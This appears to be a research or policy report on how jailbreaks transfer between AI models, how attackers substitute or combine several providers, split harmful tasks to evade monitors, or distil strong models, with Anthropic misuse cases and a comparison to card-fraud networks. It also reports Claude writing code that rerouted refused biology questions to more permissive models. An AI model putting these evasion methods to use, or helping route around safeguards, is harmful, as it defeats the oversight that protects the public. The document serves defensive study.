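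The researchers tried each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on each model and recorded how often it avoided a refusal. The table shows how closely these rates matched across models. In the table, a jailbreak is reliable if it avoided a refusal at least 90% of the time.

| What the two models share | Correlation between their rates | Chance that a reliable jailbreak for one is reliable for the other |
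|---|---|---|
| Text collection and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Text collection only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Sharing a pretraining run has a large effect, but sharing only the training text has very little. When the researchers repeated a run from the same random starting point, with the text in the same order, the correlation was only 0.844. A company will therefore largely reproduce the weaknesses of another developer's model if it starts from that model's weights, but not if it trains a new model from the same recipe.

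An attacker can still learn a good deal by practicing on a more distantly related model. More than half of the reliable jailbreaks carried over between models trained on different text in separate runs. The most effective 10% of prompts on one of these models worked only about 8% less often on the other. Picking the single best method is harder. Among 91 jailbreak templates, the best one for a model remained the best in 67% of model pairs when only the safety training was repeated, but in only 27% when pretraining was rerun on the same text.

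Two companies' models would probably have less in common than the pairs in the bottom row, since all 150 models have the same basic design and learned to refuse from the same examples. None has more than a billion parameters. The model that graded the answers also missed many refusals, so the researchers lowered its average success rate from 53% to about 28% after checking a sample by hand. The percentages in the table are therefore less reliable than the order of the rows. Hand-labelled answers from four models confirmed that sharing a pretraining run matters.

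The result means that a jailbreak test of one model may be a poor guide to the next, even if developers use the same recipe for both. Testers may need to attack the model from each new pretraining run separately.

### Practising without the other side's filters

Almost all the transfer studies test attacks on models that have no classifiers around them. CNAS notes that after developers added classifiers, a harmful request had to get past several systems instead of one. An attacker who practises on a deployment without classifiers learns nothing about them, and may draw the wrong conclusions about what works.

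Suppose an attacker tests two jailbreaks on an unfiltered copy of a model. Prompt A works 80% of the time and prompt B works 30% of the time. The attacker can't see how the better-protected service's classifiers would classify either prompt.

| Prompt | Model complies | Classifiers let it through | Works on the strong service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 15% |

Practice would lead the attacker to choose A, which is far worse. The attacker could learn this by trying both on the strong service, but each blocked attempt gives the provider evidence and could get the account closed.

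Few real tests have been run against filtered services. In a preliminary test, *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) found that jailbreaks carried over from open-weight to proprietary models 21% of the time. The test could not show how much of the remaining 79% was due to the services' input filters and how much to the models' own refusals. The difference matters because someone who got access to the same model behind weaker filters would face less filtering but the same refusals from the model.

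Layered defences can also hold up well under direct attack. In January 2026, according to CNAS, testers made 198,000 attempts to break Anthropic's defences over more than 1,700 hours and found some narrower jailbreaks but no universal one.

An attacker who has no copy of the target's classifiers may be able to imitate them. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* that outsiders could closely approximate the filters of three commercial services from their responses. Skilled attackers may not need a stand-in, since CNAS reports that expert testers have broken strongly protected models directly within hours.

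An attacker could also test prompts against the real classifiers somewhere with poor monitoring, such as a reseller relay or a service with zero data retention. Even if the provider closes the account, the attacker still knows which prompts got through and can use them elsewhere.

Attackers can therefore use a deployment for practice even if its filters are as good as any other's. If every deployment used the same classifiers, attackers could no longer choose the one with the weakest filters, but what they learned on one deployment would be more useful against the others. Noticing repeated attempts and knowing who is making them would then be more important.

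Angell and colleagues argue for classifiers outside the model. If jailbreaks transfer because models represent language in similar ways, more refusal training may not remove the weakness they exploit. An external classifier doesn't have to balance helpfulness against safety in the same answer, and its operator can inspect and upgrade it without retraining the model.

### One jailbreak, several companies

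Some jailbreaks work on commercial services from unrelated developers. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes warnings about software flaws, described two of them in a notice titled *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. According to the notice, the first affected ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral, and the second affected all of these except Meta AI. Each jailbreak used almost identical wording across services.

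Both jailbreaks use ordinary conversation, so they fit the finding that role-play transfers better than ciphers. They also show that transfer isn't limited to small open models in a laboratory. But the notice gives no success rates, calls the jailbreaks "low severity on their own", and doesn't say whether the answers gave anyone abilities they couldn't have got elsewhere. The services in 2025 also had weaker outer layers than the best-protected services have now.

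The center notified five of the companies 50 days before it published the notice, Meta 38 days before, and X, which runs Grok, only 17 days before. The center says that various vendors made statements and changed their services to block the jailbreaks, but of the seven companies with their own entries in the notice, only DeepSeek has a statement there. DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in its system's architecture. Its entry marks it as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, although the notice's main text lists it among the affected services.

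Other jailbreaks may work on fewer products. Three months earlier, the center had published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), about a jailbreak known as "Time Bandit". The notice covers only one product, which doesn't prove the jailbreak would have failed on others.

A published jailbreak can also work on services that its discoverers never tested. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (2026) tested a known jailbreak on a provider that the original study hadn't covered. There, models that had refused almost everything complied with 80% to 90% of general harmful requests and 97% to 100% of requests about financial abuse. The jailbreak became less effective when the researchers combined it with a language in which the models had less training, although such languages can be a weakness on their own. The study is a pilot,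 but it suggests that combining two weaknesses doesn't necessarily make an attack stronger.

These cases show that many services share weaknesses. Zhipu's switch from Claude Fable to models it judged less protected is an example of substitution, but neither the CERT notices nor the laboratory studies describe a case of transfer, in which an attacker perfected a jailbreak on one service and then used it on a better protected one.

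Attacks practised on a downloaded model would be hard to spot. The practice leaves no record with any provider, and the strongly protected service may receive only a polished prompt that works the first time, which could look the same as one copied from an internet forum. Attackers may seldom bother with practice, though, if a weakly protected model can already do what they want. Without more evidence, it is unclear how common this route is, but the laboratory results are a reason not to assume it is rare.

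### Putting a weaker model in front

Defenders can use transfer too. If a jailbreak made for a large model often works on small ones, a small model's answer can serve as a warning. Cai and colleagues built a safeguard on this idea.

Existing classifiers that read only the user's prompt are fast, but they can miss harmful requests that look innocent until a model answers them. Llama Guard 2, used this way, caught only 71.6% of the prompts that one automated jailbreak tool had made for a large Llama model. Classifiers that also read the answer have more information, but the large model must first write that answer, which takes time and money even if the classifier then blocks it.

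In the new design, one or more small "draft" models answer the prompt first. A classifier then checks the prompt together with these drafts. If it classifies them as unsafe, the system refuses without sending the request to the large model. The drafts can be poor answers as long as they show what kind of answer the prompt is likely to produce.

The researchers tested whether jailbreaks transfer from large models to small ones. They created 30,000 prompts against three large models and collected more than four million answers from six small models with between 125 million and about one billion parameters. Individual jailbreaks varied in how often they transferred, but the pattern of unsafe drafts was recognizably different for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

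The draft system reduced the rate of missed jailbreaks by 32.4% on average compared with a classifier given only the prompt. It also did better on average than a classifier that ran after the large model had answered, reducing missed jailbreaks by 17.4% and response time by 97% in a test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It classified 98% of harmless prompts correctly, the same as the other two, and added less than 1% to the response time for these prompts.

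The improvement varied widely around these averages. In the comparison with the slower classifier, the standard deviation was 44.7%, more than twice the average improvement, so an operator couldn't count on the drafts to help against every kind of attack. The tests also used jailbreak tools that were several years old.

The same measurements of shared weaknesses could help identify a model. Chang and colleagues used a model's responses to 50 randomly chosen jailbreak prompts to identify its pretraining run from 75 candidates, and were right 98% of the time. A developer might use a similar method to check whether a suspicious service is running a copy of its model. So far, though, the method has worked only on models that differ in the order of their safety training examples, and a company trying to hide a copy would probably fine-tune it more heavily.

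Draft models would be least useful against prompts that only a large model can understand, such as complicated ciphers. An attacker who knows about the drafts would look for a prompt that jailbreaks the large model but not the small ones. But such a prompt is hard to develop on a small stand-in model. The attacker would need another large model similar enough to the target, or would have to practise on the target itself, where the provider can see the attempts.

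## Attackers who use several providers at once

Attackers have to get past the stronger service's safeguards if they carry a jailbreak to it from another service, but not if they substitute a weaker service for it or combine several services.

Suppose a school gives its pupils an AI tutor that is good at history and will explain anything, but refuses to write essays. A free writing app will write any essay but gets the facts wrong. A pupil with an essay due on the French Revolution could let the app do everything and hand in a poor essay, which is substitution. Or the pupil could ask the tutor why bread was so expensive in 1789, who paid taxes and how much the king owed, then have the app turn the answers into an essay, which is combination. The second essay is much better because the tutor supplied the history that the app would have got wrong.

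The tutor's records show a pupil who seems interested in history. The app's records show someone turning notes into an essay, which is what the app is for. If the app runs on the pupil's own laptop, no company has a record of the essay.

Reading the tutor's records more closely wouldn't help much, because a pupil revising for a test might ask the same questions. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that one service's records can look identical whether or not the people behind separate accounts pool their answers elsewhere. The questions may not resemble each other either. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone building a robot who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The tutor could refuse to discuss bread prices, but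 that would make it much less useful for teaching history.

An attacker who can combine services may also choose differently. In the earlier made-up example, the best option was the weak service, with a net gain of 65. If using both services gave a capability of 90 at a difficulty of 15, the net gain would be 75, so the attacker would use both. Making the strong service's refusals ten times harder to get past wouldn't change this, because the attacker never asks it for anything it would refuse.

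### The first demonstration

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, were the first to demonstrate this kind of misuse with pairs of real models. They paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that mostly doesn't, and tried four kinds of task: writing a program with a deliberate security flaw, making realistic nude images, writing hacking scripts, and writing tweets to turn particular readers against a politician.

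For the programs and images, the researchers divided the work themselves. The strong model did the difficult, harmless part, such as writing a working program, and the weak model made a simple harmful change. The hacking scripts and tweets had no obvious way to be divided, so the weak model came up with three related but harmless tasks, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples when it attempted the real task.

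The researchers also tested each model on its own, both on the whole task and on all the parts of a divided task. The table gives each model's better result.

| Task | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with a deliberate flaw | Llama 2 70B: 3% | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | 43% |
| Program with a deliberate flaw | Mistral 7B: 24% | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | 50% |
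| Nude images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5: 2% | DALL-E 3: 0% | 30% |
| Hacking script | Mixtral 8x7B: 11% | Claude 3 Opus: 2% | 22% |

Dividing the task was not enough by itself, since Llama 2 70B still succeeded only 3% of the time when it did both halves. The models complemented each other because they failed for different reasons. On the hacking scripts, Claude 3 Opus refused at least 96% of the time, while the Mistral models almost always tried but usually got them wrong.

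The evidence on tweets is weaker because the experiment did not test real readers. GPT-4 simulated them, using the posting histories of accounts from a Russian disinformation operation. GPT-4 also judged the programs and scripts, which were written for exercises set by another AI model. Jones and colleagues argue that judging errors are unlikely to explain jumps as large as the one from 3% to 43%. But they did not try hard to jailbreak the strong models, so the experiment doesn't show that combining models works better than a good jailbreak.

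A company that tested Claude 3 Opus alone on the flawed programs would have measured a 0% success rate and might have concluded that it was safe to release. Success tended to rise as either model in the pair improved. A model that is safe at launch can therefore become more dangerous when a different company releases a better weak model, and pre-launch tests can't cover combinations with models that don't exist yet.

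### Measuring what the strong model adds

Combining a weak model with a strong one helps an attacker only if the weak model can't do the whole task and the strong model won't do it on request. Otherwise, the attacker can use one model for the whole task. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that strong models don't refuse the example tasks from the 2024 experiments, and they built a test that leaves such tasks out.

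Their attacker has a weak model without safeguards on a private computer and ordinary access to a strong, guarded one, and wants to finish a harmful task without being refused or noticed. The defender is the strong model's provider, which can follow one user across many conversations. They define uplift on a set of tasks *T* as

Δ(*T*) = *r*<sub>attack</sub>(*T*) − *r*<sub>weak</sub>(*T*),

where *r*<sub>attack</sub> is the success rate with the strong model's help and *r*<sub>weak</sub> is the weak model's success rate alone.

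The team had GPT-4.1 rewrite items from an existing multiple-choice test to be harder and more dangerous. They kept a question only if several strong models willing to answer it agreed on the answer, Claude refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. About 1% met all three conditions, leaving 50 biology questions and 15 on cybersecurity. The team treated the strong models' shared answer as correct, so some of the answers could be wrong.

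The table shows how often attackers using each of three approaches answered the biology questions correctly. Every attack except the direct question could call the strong model up to 12 times, and the weak model was the small Qwen2.5-7B.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Divided questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
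| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |

Dividing the questions helped most against GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. It answered about 1% of the original questions but 48% of the pieces. Attackers may therefore have more reason to divide tasks as developers get better at stopping jailbreaks.

The scores are less alarming than they look, because random guessing among four options gives 25%. The weak model scored close to that, so GPT-5's 51% is an uplift of roughly 26 percentage points. Picking the right option is also much easier than carrying out laboratory work. The gains on the cybersecurity questions were smaller, partly because models refused fewer of them to begin with.

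Combining models can add nothing if the weaker one is capable enough. The open-weight Qwen3-235B got 73% of the biology questions right both alone and with GPT-5's help. An attacker with that model could use it in place of GPT-5, whose safeguards would then make no difference on these questions. The somewhat weaker Qwen2.5-72B still improved with GPT-5's help, from 68% to 78%.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could recognize the pieces of a divided question. Given one dangerous prompt and one harmless prompt, Llama Guard 3 ranked the dangerous one as more suspicious 71% of the time when it was a jailbreak, but only 60% of the time when it was one of these pieces (chance would be 50%). Training the classifier on examples of these attacks raised the figures to 89% and 76%. The team therefore argues that a provider has to judge a user's requests together, and its own monitor,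 which does this, was more accurate.

That monitor has to link requests from the same person. An attacker can open more accounts, though each one takes time and money, and a cluster of new accounts may look suspicious. If the attacker divides the questions between two companies, neither company has the full history, even if each identifies the user perfectly.

### Weak models that direct strong ones

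In these experiments, the attacker divided each task once, at the start. In newer experiments, the weak model runs the project and uses each answer to decide what to ask next. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b a set of difficult hacking exercises. It solved none of them alone, but it solved 37% to 40% when it could direct several copies of GPT-5.2. Each copy received what looked like an ordinary engineering job. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught nearly all attacks divided within a single conversation, but only about 20% of those divided across separate conversations.

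*Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) ran a similar test with newer models. Small open-weight models with their refusals removed could consult GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 about one technical problem at a time, and each consultation began with no memory of the others. The team counted only exercises that the strong model could solve but refused under a strict policy, and that the small model had failed in up to three attempts without help.

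| Small model in charge | Competition exercises, with GPT-5.5 | Competition exercises, with Opus 4.8 | Flaws in real software, with GPT-5.5 | Flaws in real software, with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |

The small model's ability to manage the work made a big difference. On one exercise, Gemma-4-31B consulted the strong model three times, tested each answer and succeeded. Muse-Glimmer-30B, a model of about the same size, consulted Opus 4.8 between 18 and 27 times per attempt and failed every time. It repeatedly sent Opus requests to read files that only Muse could open.

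The researchers had added the strict policy as an instruction. Without it, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 solved all the counted exercises when asked directly, with their normal safeguards on, so a real attacker would not have needed to divide them. The experiment is good evidence that dividing a task can defeat a rule against it, but it doesn't measure how much division helps against the safeguards these companies use.

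The team also tested requests related to biological weapons, scoring the answers out of 100. Gemma-4-31B averaged 62 alone, 75 with software that helped it plan and gave it information about the scoring, and 83 when it could also consult a strong model. The software therefore raised the score more than the strong model did. Consulting a strong model added little on the requests closest to using a weapon, where GPT-5.5's classifiers often blocked the questions. Grok-4.3 graded the answers and was also one of the two models consulted. A better-written plan may not help anyone in a laboratory.

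A strong model can partly refuse a suspicious question and still give too much away. Liao and colleagues split each of 600 harmful aims into five neutral-sounding questions and put them to eight models. GPT-5.2 refused 2% of the questions outright and partly refused another 19%, but the partial refusals still contained usable fragments. DeepSeek's model refused 11% outright, which gave the attacker less usable material. Partial answers may be a good response to honest users with borderline questions, but they also help an attacker who is collecting fragments.

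None of these experiments measured an attack spread over several guarded providers. Russinovich and colleagues used one strong model at a time and list distribution across providers as future work. With more providers, each would see less of the attack, but the attacker would need more accounts and have to track more unfinished work.

### Combining models before the attack

An attacker can also train the weak model on the strong model's answers in advance, a method called distillation. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, 2026) fine-tuned an open-weight Llama model on harmless chemistry answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tested it on eight dangerous chemistry tasks. The training closed about 39% of the gap between the original Llama model and a jailbroken Claude. For example, if those two had scored 20 and 70, the trained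 model would have scored about 40.

Once the training is finished, the attacker no longer needs Claude, so Claude's provider can't observe the dangerous requests. Classifiers still offered some protection, because training on openly harmful answers worked better than training on harmless ones. The size of the gain is uncertain because the AI judge that graded the answers marked them down for only about half of the mistakes researchers had planted, although it agreed with human experts 88% of the time about which of two answers was better.

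### The platform that rerouted refused questions

Most of the public evidence on real attackers who use several models comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of Claude. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* quotes the company's warning that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Anthropic also could investigate only people who had used Claude at some point, so the cases can show that a method exists but not how common it is.

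In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can help people design vaccines, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus. Although the classifier blocked every exchange about the application, Anthropic investigated further, partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

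The request had come through the virology platform mentioned earlier, which used zero data retention to hide its content. The platform served dozens of life scientists with links to civilian and military institutions, and sent its traffic through servers in the United States to get around Anthropic's regional block. Its developers also used Claude, through unofficial resellers and fake accounts, to build the platform. They knew the scientists disliked having questions blocked, so they added a fallback that sent a question to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse it.

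Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator was back within days, and within weeks the developers were working from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

The developers then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Before releasing the change, they tested it with questions that Claude normally refuses, and the test failed if any of these questions reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developers had described as a fix for excessive refusals.

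This change probably made the platform harder for Anthropic to detect, because investigators had originally found it through a blocked request. If the sensitive questions go straight to another company, Anthropic receives only the harmless ones, and the other company may not know that Claude would have refused the questions it answers.

For any single question, this was substitution, but the project as a whole was closer to combination, because Claude kept helping to edit the virus researchers' documents and write the platform's software while other models were used for the sensitive biology. Anthropic doesn't report what those models answered or how capable they were, so outsiders can't tell how much uplift the scientists got.

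The intentions of the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases are also unclear. The company says it does not claim that they meant harm, and a vaccine researcher tired of needless refusals might have wanted the same feature. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, mostly ordinary civilian science. The later documents from the virus project emphasized that the changes would make the virus lose functions, which could be an honest description or an attempt to make the work look safer.

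### When the weaker model is too weak

In the same month, Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States who was using Claude to plan work on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. This work could help scientists recognize a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create one. The researcher used a server in the United States to hide that they were in a location Anthropic does not support, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.

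Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so all the exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired that model, Claude Haiku 4.5. These models had lighter safeguards because they can't do biology at an expert level. Anthropic estimates that they gave mostly clerical help with analysing data and designing studies, and much less uplift than a stronger model would have.

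This is substitution too, but here the safeguards helped, because they left the researcher with a model that wasn't good enough to make much difference. The virology platform's developers had looked beyond Anthropic for models that would answer. The bird flu researcher could have done the same, and Anthropic might not have seen it. Its estimate therefore covers only the help from Claude, which may not be all the AI help the researcher got.

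In both cases, people moved their questions to a more permissive model. Neither case involved developing a jailbreak on a weak model and then using it on a strong one. The cases therefore support concern about substitution and combination, but they don't show how often jailbreaks are transferred this way.

### Different models for different jobs

Some operations use several providers mainly because each model is good at something different. The network of fake dating apps gave separate jobs to at least three models. Customers were mostly talking to Claude, which played more than 4,700 characters and talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. A small model from another developer suggested replies for paid workers, who joined video calls to convince customers that the apps were real. An image model made the profile pictures.

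The operators don't seem to have divided the work to avoid refusals, since Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. But the division still limited what each provider could see, and a request for a portrait or a friendly reply gives little sign of fraud.

Attackers can also use a strong model to build a tool that a weaker model then runs. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write most of a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system used a model on the service's own computers to write reports on people's phone numbers. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the system kept working.

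Like the rocket developers in Yemen, an Iranian operator building spyware divided its work but used a single provider. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards worked less consistently when the operator split the work into smaller sessions. Anthropic could still search its own records for the pieces. In the dating-app case, other companies held some of the pieces, and they couldn't see what their models had been part of until Anthropic shared what it knew.

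## How payment networks share defences, and where AI differs

Shops have a similar problem with stolen cards. Suppose a thief uses one card to buy headphones online, petrol in Leeds and a watch in Lyon, all within an hour. Each seller sees an ordinary purchase. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard can see all three because the payments pass through it. It also has rules about who pays when a payment is fraudulent. AI providers could copy parts of this system, but other parts depend on features of card payments that AI services lack.

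### One card payment

Suppose Priya buys a coat with a Visa card. The shop sends her card details to its bank, called the acquirer, which passes them to Visa. Visa forwards them to the issuer, the bank that gave Priya the card, and the issuer approves or declines the payment. According to Visa's *Fiscal 2025 Annual Report*, it processed 258 billion transactions that year and had nearly 14,500 financial institutions as clients. Visa doesn't issue cards or lend money, so it doesn't compete for cardholders with the banks whose payments it examines.

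Visa scores the payment for fraud on its way to the issuer, and says it does this in real time for every transaction on its network. The scoring system looks at up to 400 attributes of a payment, according to Visa's page on its fraud tools, and at up to two years of the account's history, according to Visa's *Risk Essentials*. Priya's coat purchase would probably get a low score if she often shops at that store. Three gift card purchases in ten minutes, in a country she has never visited, would probably get a high one. Her bank might notice that without Visa's help, but it couldn't see that cards from twenty other banks were being used to buy gift cards at the same shop.

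The issuer decides whether to approve a payment and can set its own rules, such as declining high-scoring payments from abroad. Visa, which sells the scoring service, estimates that it prevents $30 billion of fraud a year, though nobody can be sure that every declined payment would have been fraudulent. An early version saved its first 15 issuers $20 million in its first year, according to American Banker's *How Visa built out its fraud-fighting tech with machine learning*.

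Visa and the issuer, the cardholder's bank, find out later whether they were right about a payment. If a cardholder spots a purchase she didn't make, she tells her bank. The bank reports the fraud to Visa and may dispute the payment to try to recover the money from the shop through the shop's bank. Under Visa's *Core Rules and Product and Service Rules* (2024), an issuer must report counterfeit-card fraud before it can dispute the payment, and it has 120 days to do so. Banks therefore have a financial reason to report fraud, and their reports show which scores were wrong.

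These reports are slow. Visa gives issuers up to 60 days after the transaction to file one, or 30 days after the cardholder tells them about the fraud, according to Kern's *The importance of reporting your cardholders' debit card fraud*. The Green Sheet, a trade magazine, says this delay makes the reports a poor early indicator. They are more useful for improving the scoring and for finding merchants with persistent fraud.

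They can also be wrong. Priya might have forgotten the coat, or her son might have bought it. The shop's bank can reply with evidence, such as an earlier purchase from the same phone and card that she didn't dispute. If a cardholder disputes five payments as fraud within a year, the issuer must check whether the cardholder is abusing the system. In Latin America, Visa also requires issuers to report at least 95% of fraud and classify at least 90% of the reports correctly. In the Asia-Pacific region, an issuer that fails to fix its violations can lose the right to dispute fraud.

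### Rules for careless members

A fraud score gives a careless shop no reason to take more care, so the networks add rules. Businesses that handle card data must meet a common security standard, PCI DSS. If they suspect someone has stolen the data, they must tell Visa within three days, according to Visa's June 2026 guidance on data compromises. Issuers can then recover some of their costs from the acquirer responsible.

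Visa also charges members whose fraud stays high. Under the 2024 rules, an issuer with too much fraud or too many disputes in its customers' remote payments has three months to find the cause. Charges begin in the fourth month, and the issuer must give Visa a plan for reducing the problem. The issuer leaves the programme only after three months below the limits. Visa has separate programmes for merchants and acquirers. In Europe, it also identifies the 15 issuers and 15 acquirers with the most fraud by value for possible review.

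In the United States, an acquirer that expels a merchant for any of several specified reasons must add it to a shared list by the end of the next day. The entry includes the names of the people behind the business, which makes it harder for them to start again under another business name. One of the specified reasons is passing off another merchant's sales as one's own, much as a reseller relay passes off its customers' requests to an AI model as its own.

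The networks can also make the party with weaker protection pay for fraud. The best-known example came with chip cards. A magnetic stripe carries the same data every time, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip generates a new code for each payment, so copied data is nearly useless. But this works only if the issuer has put a chip in the card and the shop has a terminal that can read it.

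US issuers used to pay for most fraud committed in person. In October 2015, the networks changed the rules for counterfeit cards, as Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) explain in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (EMV is the technical standard for chip cards):

| | Shop can read chips | Shop can't read chips |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer has put a chip in the card | Issuer generally pays | Shop pays |
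| Issuer hasn't put a chip in the card | Issuer generally pays | Issuer generally pays |

This resembles the negligence rule that Varian recommends, and compliance with the standard of care is unusually easy to check because a terminal either reads chips or doesn't.

### Where the fraud went

Britain introduced chip cards with PINs about a decade before the United States. Losses on face-to-face payments in British shops fell from £218.8 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007, according to *Card fraud up by a quarter*, a YourMoney article. But fraud abroad using stolen British card details rose by 77% in 2007.

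The table's 2004 figures come from Pinsent Masons, a law firm, and its 2008 figures come from Electronic Payments International and The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact*. The later figures come from King's *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (2019).

| Year | Counterfeit fraud on UK cards | All fraud on UK cards | Fraud per £100 spent |
|---|---|---|---|
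| 2004 | £129.7 million | £504 million | 14p |
| 2008 | £169.8 million | £609.9 million | 12p |
| 2010 | £47.6 million | £365.2 million | 7.4p |
| 2017 | £24.2 million | £566.0 million | 7.0p |

Counterfeit fraud was higher in 2008 than before the change. British cards still had a magnetic stripe, so criminals copied it and used the duplicates in countries where shops and cash machines didn't read chips. Because the fraud had moved abroad, British banks couldn't stop it by adding more chip terminals at home. Counterfeit fraud on British cards later fell much further, which King attributes partly to the spread of chip cards elsewhere, especially in the United States.

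Australia had the same problem inside its own borders. Shops there faced the new liability rules in 2013 and 2014, but cash machines had until the end of 2016 to accept chips. Counterfeit fraud rose after the shops' deadline because criminals could still use copied cards at cash machines, and it fell sharply in 2017.

Chips don't protect online or telephone purchases, where the seller never touches the card. In 2017 these remote payments accounted for £409.4 million of British card fraud, or 72% of the total. This doesn't prove that chips pushed criminals online. Electronic Payments International reports that British remote fraud rose by 243% between 2001 and 2008, while spending on online shopping rose by 524%, so remote fraud could have grown this much without any criminals switching to it. American Banker argues that online shopping and data breaches caused the growth, and that chips had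 nothing to do with it. This claim is too strong, because remote fraud might have grown more slowly without chips.

The US figures fit displacement better. The table's data come from *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018), except for one rate from King.

| Payments | Fraud in 2015 | Fraud in 2016 | Per $100 spent, 2015 | Per $100 spent, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
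| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion | 12.2 cents | 9.3 cents |
| Remote | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion | 15.5 cents | 18.7 cents |

Remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion. If the rate had stayed at 15.5 cents, growth in remote spending would have added about $0.4 billion. The higher rate added the other $0.8 billion, which is close to the fall in fraud committed in person. This suggests that displacement could account for up to two-thirds of the increase, if the remote rate would otherwise have stayed the same. Data breaches or better attack tools could also have raised the rate, so the true share may be much lower.

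It is also hard to say how much of the fall in counterfeit fraud came from the new liability rule. The Federal Reserve (2018) reports that this fraud fell from $3 billion to $2.6 billion in the first year, while the share of in-person spending that used a chip rose from 3.2% to 26.4%. The rule gave shops a strong reason to buy chip terminals, but some would have bought them anyway, and there was no comparable group of American shops without the rule.

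Hayashi and colleagues found that merchants' losses on in-person payments without a PIN rose sixfold as a share of sales. Merchants lost over 9 cents per $100 on magnetic stripe payments and only 0.02 cents on chip payments. This gap mostly reflects the rule, which moved the cost of fraud to shops that hadn't upgraded. It doesn't measure how much chips cut fraud, because issuers generally pay for fraud on chip payments and the study counted only merchants' losses. Fraud disputes also rose at petrol stations, which were exempt until 2020. Hayashi and colleagues think criminals were working harder to exploit the stripe while they still could.

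The gains didn't last everywhere. In a later briefing for the Kansas City Fed, Hayashi calculated that counterfeit fraud on US debit cards fell from 9.0 cents per $100 in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017 on networks that traditionally relied on signatures, such as Visa and Mastercard, but was back at 9.1 cents in 2021. On networks that traditionally use PINs, it fell from 3.2 to 1.7 cents between 2015 and 2021. One possible reason for the rebound is that criminals made counterfeit cards with damaged chips, so terminals went back to reading the stripe. A new defence is less useful if customers can still get the old one. The same problem arises when a cloud provider keeps selling an AI model after its developer has retired it.

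Protecting remote payments separately helped. In France, remote fraud fell sharply in 2016 and 2017 as banks and merchants added stronger identity checks, according to King. The European Union later made such checks a legal requirement for many payments. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) reports that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the requirement doesn't apply, though some of that gap may exist because payments abroad are riskier anyway. Identity checks are little help when criminals trick the account holder into making the payment, which is increasingly common, according to the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025).

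Criminals kept finding the least protected kind of payment, but they didn't recover everything they had lost. Britons lost half as much to card fraud per £100 spent in 2017 as in 2004, so a shared defence can be worth having even if many attackers get around it.

### What makes a payment network work

The card system relies on five conditions: payments pass through a common channel, each payment produces a standard record, victims report losses fairly promptly and reliably, rules determine who pays for each loss, and the network can expel members who break the rules. The table shows how far four ways of supplying AI models meet these conditions. In the table, routing services are gateways such as OpenRouter.

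| Condition | Developer's own service | Cloud platform | Routing service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common channel | Only for its own models | For several developers' models | For several providers, if customers use it | No |
| Standard record | Yes for accounts, hard for conversations | Yes for accounts, with storage that varies by model | Yes for requests, if it keeps them | No |
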